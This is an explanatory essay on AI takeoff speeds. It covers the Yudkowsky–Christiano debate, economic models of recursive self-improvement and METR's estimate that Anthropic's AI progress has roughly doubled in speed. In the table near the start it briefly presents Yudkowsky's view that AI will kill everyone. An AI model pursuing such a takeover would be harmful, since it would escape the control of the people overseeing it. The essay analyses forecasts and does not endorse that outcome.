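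### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued mostly at a distance until September 2021. That month, Yudkowsky spent an evening on a chat server criticising "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage, and Christiano joined the discussion. They talked again the following week with Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI progress from trends in computing power. They spent much of the time working out where they disagreed.

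| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to world output first? | It very likely grows 10% in some year, and probably doubles within four years | It stays on trend until AI kills everyone |
| How much money goes into AI? | Trillions of dollars | Much less, since regulation limits the profits |
| Where does the decisive system come from? | The same technology as products that already earn large sums | Possibly an odd prototype that never earned much |
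| How long does the last stage take? | A year or two | Anywhere from two hours to two years |

Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and so on until AI greatly sped up programming. He thought a product like Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might quickly come to earn less than $10 million a year and then double that annually. In his view, AI's overall output would keep doubling about once a year until AI contributed more to AI research than people did. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

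Yudkowsky thought that regulators would keep most AI out of the physical economy. For example, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before it could get approval to sell it. He was much less sure about the period before the end than about the end itself, and thought there could be a strange few months or years of "half-genius systems".

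Cotra noticed that Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't disagree much about how long the last stage would take. Christiano and colleagues all agreed that an AI able to reach superintelligence in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but disagreed about whether the gap would be more than two years. Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need might halve each year. At that rate it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, and the slower AI would have reached superintelligence long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from effectively infinite to very short when AI crossed some threshold.

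His main evidence for a threshold was still the human brain. If more brain tissue were enough for intelligence, he argued, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. Elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, and a big animal uses a smaller share of its energy on its brain. He concluded that human ancestors must have had better "algorithms". Christiano agreed that algorithms mattered but thought the important improvements came much earlier, since brains have grown at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds. He attributed most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to brain size. He estimated, by extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans, that a chimpanzee would be about four standard deviations below the human average, comparable to an IQ of 40.

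Yudkowsky found that comparison implausible, but conceded that about 95% of the advantages human ancestors had over dinosaurs should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Cotra pointed out that he had argued that algorithms improved after the dinosaurs, but not that a major new one appeared after humans split from chimpanzees. He replied that his view didn't require a major new algorithm in the same way. That makes the chimpanzee comparison weaker evidence than he usually takes it to be.

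### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including test scores, wages, the price of computing and the size of industries, and planned to make his predictions by extrapolating trends. Yudkowsky said that over a few years he would do the same, or ask a good forecaster who would, so their predictions would mostly have agreed. Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions were about the final stage, when he expected nobody would be left to collect on a bet.

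He expected more surprises than Christiano did, but couldn't say where they would come. In 2015, he could not have said that Go in particular would break its trend. Forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, which it did, and he had not disagreed with them. Cotra suggested betting on a group of benchmarks, so he could win if several of them jumped, but they never settled on one.

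They also tried to bet on how AI would overcome the limits of GPT-3, which both thought didn't really understand what was going on. Christiano expected larger models with modest adjustments to be enough, while Yudkowsky expected a major change in design. Christiano listed possible changes for Yudkowsky to classify, and Yudkowsky called several of them large. Christiano replied that by this standard the field was already making large changes more than once a year. Neither could then say what result would count against his own view.

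Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on a few signs that would favour one view over the other. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, an observer should begin to lean slightly towards Christiano's view, and that $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps twenty to one. Christiano said he would lean towards Yudkowsky's view if the AI industry grew slowly, if AI looked very capable but did little useful work, or if performance rose sharply above its usual trend with model size.

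About three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question to bet on. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date. Astral Codex Ten advised readers to move only "a little" towards Yudkowsky's view if an AI won. That seems right, because fast improvement in mathematics is compatible with a smooth takeoff.

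Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, but after his debate with Yudkowsky he still put the chance of a fast one, by his output-doubling test, at about 30%. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling at 69%, about four points lower than before the debate.

### Have language models proved the gradualists right?

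Companies have sold language models for years, improving them from one version to the next, and AI investment has grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, in line with Christiano's forecast. The forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that even GPT-3, which had shocked many people, was roughly on trend. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend.

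The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have told from that measure what the models would be able to do. A score of 0.95 might belong to a toy, 0.90 to a model that was still largely useless, and 0.80 to a useful one. Yudkowsky agreed, and expects such smooth lines to continue until the end of the world. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

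Christiano answered that he would make gradualist predictions about income and jobs as well as test scores. Commercial use is therefore better evidence for his view than Barnett's graph, because it reflects what people find useful.

Yudkowsky's defenders can still say that nothing important has been tested, and that the disagreement was always about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. A long run of improving chatbots doesn't contradict what he told Christiano in 2021. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a pretty big deal ten years later without any general intelligence, and he mentioned AI companions as a possible hundred-billion-dollar industry.

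Christiano pointed out at the time that, on this defence, Yudkowsky can't claim AlphaGo or GPT-3 as support if his view predicts nothing unusual before the last stage. Yudkowsky's view did rule out something earlier, though. When Christiano described an industry with trillions of dollars in investment and revenue, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has since moved a long way in that direction, although world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

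In the early part of Christiano's forecast, weaker systems are useful and attract money, as language models have done. The later part begins when AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, including the work people still do slowly. Christiano thought the next doubling might come six months after that and another three months later, while Yudkowsky thought AI might need only hours.

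## When does AI doing AI research lead to runaway progress?

Progress runs away when each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Christiano expected AI to reach this point gradually. If the speed-up is too small to offset that difficulty, progress would slow down even if AI took over every researcher's job.

Economists have turned this idea into a condition that they can in principle check against data. Most of their work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps AI progress accelerating while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. A software loop could run much faster than one that has to wait for new chips and data centres.

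### A model of the loop

Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a laboratory gets from each chip. Research raises S, but it becomes harder as the easy improvements run out. A common way to write this is:

increase in S per month = a constant × S^(1 − 1/r) × research effort

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times S doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose a laboratory has put 1,000 researcher-years into its software and puts in another 1,000. S will double once if r is 1 and twice if r is 2.

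Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of research effort, and dividing both sides by S to get a percentage rate, gives:

growth rate of S = a constant × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter only if r is above 1.

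When r is exactly 1, doubling S halves the percentage each researcher adds to it but also doubles the number of researchers, so the pace stays the same. When r is 1.2, each researcher adds 56% as much as before, and having twice as many makes progress 12% faster. When r is 0.8, each adds 42% as much, so progress is 16% slower even with twice as many researchers.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next nine go like this:

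| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months | 75 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 57 months | 295 months |

In all three cases the software ends up about 1,000 times as efficient. The difference between the cases is small at first but becomes huge later. The second doubling takes 10.7 months when r is 1.2 and 14.3 months when it is 0.8, so someone with slightly noisy data might not be able to tell for years whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. When r is 1.2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 110 months, which is impossible, so it must stop being accurate before then.

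Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, put current figures into a similar model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person eight hours. That works out at 20 million automated researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

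Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and an r of about 1.4, and calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so laboratories would make a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks.

Part of that speed comes from the model's generous assumption that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that doubling the researchers at best doubles progress, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With that limit and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, so r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

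### What the model leaves out

The model has no delays, but a large training run can take three months or more, and in the example with an r of 1.2, doublings take less than three months from the fourteenth onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't approach infinity on a fixed date unless the time each trip round the loop takes quickly shrinks towards zero. With a fixed delay, progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation were a bigger step than the last. Laboratories may be able to shorten the delay by repeatedly improving an existing AI model instead of training a new one.

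The model also keeps r constant. Physical limits will eventually push it below 1, but nobody knows how much better AI will be by then.

A more awkward problem is that "software efficiency" covers two things. A laboratory that makes its model cheaper to run can run proportionally more automated researchers. Cheaper training instead gives it a more capable model for the same money, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. Most estimates of r use training efficiency, although the number of automated researchers depends on running costs.

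In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to treating researchers' ability and numbers as interchangeable. He points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could, a more capable AI system may be worth far more than the standard model allows, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

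Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, and much of AI research allows similar checks. Biology often requires slow and expensive experiments, so AI could become extremely good at AI research while getting better at drug development much more slowly.

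### Diminishing returns

In computer hardware, farming and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. The more quickly research gets harder, the lower r will be.

Tadepalli compares his own estimate of r with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

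| Field | Researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Recent AI, mainly the cost of running it | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it.

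Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and could make the estimate of r too high or too low. A bigger problem is that computing power was growing rapidly in the same years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only modest ones in small runs. If researchers attribute such gains to software alone, they will overestimate what software could do with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates of r also ignore improvements that laboratories make to a model after its main training run, which could make the estimates too low.

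Chan and colleagues conclude, with caveats about the data, that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. The estimated ranges mostly include 1, so they are weak support for that conclusion. The estimates do show that an explosion doesn't require returns unlike anything seen before in computing.

### Experiments and computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI that usually means training models. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that once served a thousand people, most might spend their time waiting for results. Whether they could still speed up research depends on how well better thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

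Economists measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, the shortage caps progress. Suppose a laboratory relies equally on researchers and chips, and gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. In the usual formula, an elasticity of 2 makes its research about 30 times as productive. An elasticity of 0.5 makes it just under twice as productive, and adding even more researchers could never fully double it.

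Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest they could easily substitute computing power for researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

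Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow along with a company's best models. They counted how many nearly full-size experiments the company's research computing could run, rather than the total amount of computing. Chips had become cheaper, but the experiments had grown so much that the cost of each one rose faster than wages. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

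If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if ideas become *easier* to find as software improves. But human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing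 and final training runs used 10%. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about experiments, and more spending data wouldn't necessarily show which is right. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were just as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the same compute. But a fixed advantage like that would only raise the limit on progress. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient software isn't enough by itself, because it improves the experiments and the full-size model in equal proportion.

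Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a shortage of chips could stop an explosion. Some better algorithms work only in large training runs. In the extreme case, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could keep discovering better algorithms but get no further benefit from them until it bought more chips.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a day, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The project now takes one day instead of ten. It will still take a day until AI can also do the tenth step, however much better AI becomes at the other nine.

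Tadepalli's model separates AI's *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, from its *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly for progress to run away. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining more automated workers. Earlier models assumed that AI had already taken over all research. His depends instead on how fast the human share shrinks, so runaway progress can happen even though AI never quite takes over everything.

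Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimated capability from METR's time horizons. He assumed that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and used the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to represent the lengths of research tasks. On those assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. To estimate efficiency, he looked mainly at the rate of decline in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, and combined this with three estimates of training efficiency.

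He then compared both with the growth of research staff at leading laboratories. The resulting return has to be above 1 for both capability and efficiency. The return for capability was well above that, at 3.45. The return for efficiency was 1.07, since efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold.

To see how much the uncertainty mattered, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the runs, so it is more likely than capability to be what prevents an explosion. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs, but he warns against treating that as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. The speed of efficiency progress made the biggest difference. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared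 with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The efficiency result is also sensitive to the choice of measure. Tadepalli thinks the science-test measure is closest to what his model needs, but he averaged it with the training estimates because it relies on few AI models. On its own, it would have given a return of about 1.36 instead of 1.07.

His model also deliberately covers only the chips that run automated researchers, not the computing power that laboratories use for experiments and training. A laboratory could therefore pass both of his tests and still be limited by Whitfill and Wu's ceiling. The 49% would probably be lower in a model that included that possibility.

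### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or hardware. They follow a small improvement around the loop:

1. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points.
2. The better model makes research more productive by some unknown amount.
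3. A 1% rise in research effort eventually brings about 1% more software efficiency.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must make research at least 1% more productive, so one ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

One estimate of what a point is worth now compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is too little for a self-sustaining loop.

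The real figure was probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and helping engineers work faster doesn't speed up the experiments they are waiting for. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. However, 9% is an average over more than a year. If the first ten points had each added 5% and the last six had each added 15%, the average would be the same, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

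Cunningham and Whitfill worked on both this paper and the earlier study with Wu. Writing for METR, they call the calculation "very loose". They see several reasons why an acceleration might fade but find none of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. If the rest of their numbers stayed the same, Naam's estimate would mean that those 16 ECI points had made research only about 30–60% faster, rather than four times as fast. Different estimates of how much AI helps researchers can therefore explain the whole gap, and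 outsiders can't measure that help, while staff may misjudge it.

Naam has some evidence that benchmarks exaggerate this help. OpenAI reported that its models, working without human intervention, finished 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam puts their time horizon, the length of task they can finish 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes. A rule of thumb based on ECI scores would predict about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models.

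Tadepalli's calculation could still hold if the time horizon is low, because it depends only on how fast the horizon grows. But Naam also found that OpenAI's results in July were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. If that continued, people's share of research would stop shrinking, and capability would become the main obstacle to an explosion. Some of the apparent lack of progress might come from employees giving better models harder work.

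The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that an explosion will happen because each further gain in AI has cost more, even as progress has accelerated, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows of the worked example. Even when r is 1.2, a fixed number of researchers would take about 1.8 times as long over each doubling as over the last. An explosion happens only if the number of automated researchers grows fast enough to compensate, so Garicano and Imas's finding is the strongest evidence against one if progress also needs more money for chips.

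Naam has also argued that large groups of AI agents achieve less together than many people believe, so each doubling of the automated workforce would add less. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has suddenly become very good, because both reward a tireless search for easy gains. METR has since attributed most of a recent acceleration inside Anthropic to AI, which also suggests a stronger feedback loop than Naam estimated.

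Even if Patel is right, the easy gains could run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at problems with answers that a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster on a chip. If that code already runs at half the chip's theoretical maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Progress would accelerate and then slow down, unless AI had also learned to improve the parts of the system that are harder to check.

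The sceptics' measurements and Chan and colleagues' forecast can both be right, because they describe different stages. Naam estimates how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all of it, when every gain in efficiency would add to the research workforce. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so if Naam is right, the present loop doesn't qualify. But the loop will get stronger as people hand over more tasks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, which would put a fully automated loop close to that threshold.

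A software loop that fell slightly short of sustaining its own acceleration might still keep accelerating with outside funding. Better AI earns more revenue, which laboratories can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software one, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. That acceleration would be slower, because someone has to build the chips and connect them to a power supply. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

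## Is AI progress already speeding up?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, capability scores should be rising faster than they used to, and several are. But the best-documented change dates from 2024, when AI was still of little help to its developers, so a feedback loop probably didn't cause it. A second acceleration seems to have started inside Anthropic in late 2025, but most of the evidence about it is secret.

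### Public scores

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures in April: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes built for the paper, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from a coding test called WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a fixed date.

A flexible curve is easy to fit to old data, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted new data. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, used it to predict the scores of later models and recorded the error. Then they added the next model and repeated the process. Their main criterion was the error over the six months after each cut-off. They also checked whether leaving out a single model would have changed which curve performed best.

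On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. They arrived in 2024, at the same time as companies let models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts.

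The best-fitting curve is two straight lines with a bend between them, which is what one would expect if several companies adopted a new training method within a few months. A strengthening feedback loop would keep bending the line upwards. Epoch AI can't rule that out, because several steadily accelerating curves also fit individual measures well. The study is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weak evidence about whether it has kept speeding up since.

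The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated on training models for such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. So the acceleration may be limited to tasks of that kind. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

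Revenue avoids the problem of what a test measures, but total revenue can accelerate for years without any company speeding up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose the slower company always grows 3.5-fold a year and the faster one tenfold. Total revenue grows about 4.2-fold a year when the faster company earns a tenth of it, and almost sevenfold when that company earns half.

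### When the tests run out

More recent time horizons are hard to interpret because METR has too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and some longer ones that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, a few results can make the difference between an estimate of 16 hours and one of 60. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters can therefore no longer use these estimates to tell whether horizons are doubling every four months or every two.

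Combined indexes have a milder form of the same problem. In the mathematics index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply success rises with ability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. At five units better the chance is 99.3%, and at six it is 99.8%. On a test of 200 such questions, the models five and six units better would differ by less than one correct answer on average. An index can separate them reliably only if somebody keeps adding harder questions.

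### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's records and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they worked only from documents and conversations and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

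METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the earlier rate at about 13.6 points a year, so the new rate would be roughly 26.

The report also gives a broader judgement, based partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish. Most of the METR staff who worked on it think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The past year would have brought less than four months of extra progress at 1.3 times the earlier rate, and two extra years at 3 times.

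The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable alternative analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

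The 1.4 figure is probably more relevant to takeoff, because a company that starts behind can improve unusually fast by catching up, without the world's most advanced AI improving any faster. Ramez Naam thinks catching up accounts for much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration. But METR studied only Anthropic, so the 1.4 presumably leaves out any unreleased models at other companies. If those models were also ahead of the companies' public ones, 1.4 would be too low.

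### What the unreleased models add

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the publicly available models, taken alone, could mean that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier leading models, or about five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the line.

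A one-time jump and a permanently faster rate can look the same for some time. Suppose a company's score has been rising by one point a month. In one case it jumps six points and then returns to one point a month, and in the other it starts rising by two points a month. After six months, both scores have gone up by 12. After a year, one has gone up by 18 and the other by 24. Scores from later models distinguish the two cases, and Anthropic's latest models were unreleased.

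METR included several newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Their capabilities continued to rise further above the old trend line. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer models. The two estimates share most of their data, so the second does little to confirm the first. But the new models make the explanation that progress sped up in a single step much less plausible.

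The comparison is fair only if METR dates old and new models in the same way. If it dated a new model by the day Anthropic's staff could first use it, but an old model by a public release that came four months after staff access, the two would appear four months too close together and progress would look faster than it was. According to Brinsa, METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date a model became available to most employees.

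### How much of it is due to AI?

METR says it is confident that growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's speedup. This growth was already contributing to the old rate of progress, so it could explain a faster rate only if the growth itself had accelerated. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of the company's work.

If so, the other sources of progress must have more than doubled. Suppose that half of Anthropic's former progress came from growth in training compute and half from everything else. If the contribution from compute stayed the same, the contribution from everything else would have had to triple for the total to double. METR's researchers had thought a large acceleration unlikely for this reason, and because they expected further improvements to become harder to find.

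They tentatively guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's old rate of progress was 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and the rate would be 1.2 without it. AI would then be making the company's progress about two-thirds faster. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make very important contributions to training on its own, though the researchers saw "signs of life". So the process doesn't yet meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement.

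The 80% figure isn't a measurement, and employees' own numbers are much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. Respondents put little effort into them, and a company doesn't necessarily move faster when its employees do.

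AI can speed up part of a researcher's job much more than the whole job. If it makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the job and no faster at the other half, the whole job goes about 1.85 times as fast. With a sixfold gain on the same half, the whole job would go about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the reported gain from sixfold to twelvefold therefore helps the researcher get only about 8% more done.

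In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Researchers can estimate how much AI is speeding up work by counting code instead of asking people how productive they feel. Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving his own opinion, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Assuming that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, he concludes from several standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

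Under one such formula, which gives coding and all other work equal weight, eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much output. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output doubles. The result therefore depends on a judgement about code quality that outsiders cannot check. It is also an estimate of researchers' output, and models can improve more slowly than that output grows if experiments limit progress.

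According to Naam, Garicano and Imas, the economists who doubt that an explosion will happen, found that a large part of the speed-up probably came from inputs such as spending, which had been growing faster. They didn't settle how big a part AI played. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, since spending also pays for staff, data and the computing power used in experiments. But it makes the 80% figure look less secure, because METR's case for AI's contribution depends on how much the remaining inputs can explain.

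METR lists other ways it might be wrong. AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, so progress on less tidy work may be slower. The company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make almost any later period look fast. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

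METR also looked for obstacles that could stop progress within the next 12 months, including shortages of data and of compute for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a significant one. This is relevant to the dispute about whether experiments cap the speed of automated research, since people with access to a laboratory's records might already be able to see a hard limit. But METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it received more detail, and says it isn't confident that it has found them all.

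### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can see METR's conclusion about bottlenecks but can't tell whether they would have reached it themselves.

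Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make the report harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would increase the danger by helping other companies go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is helping. He promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

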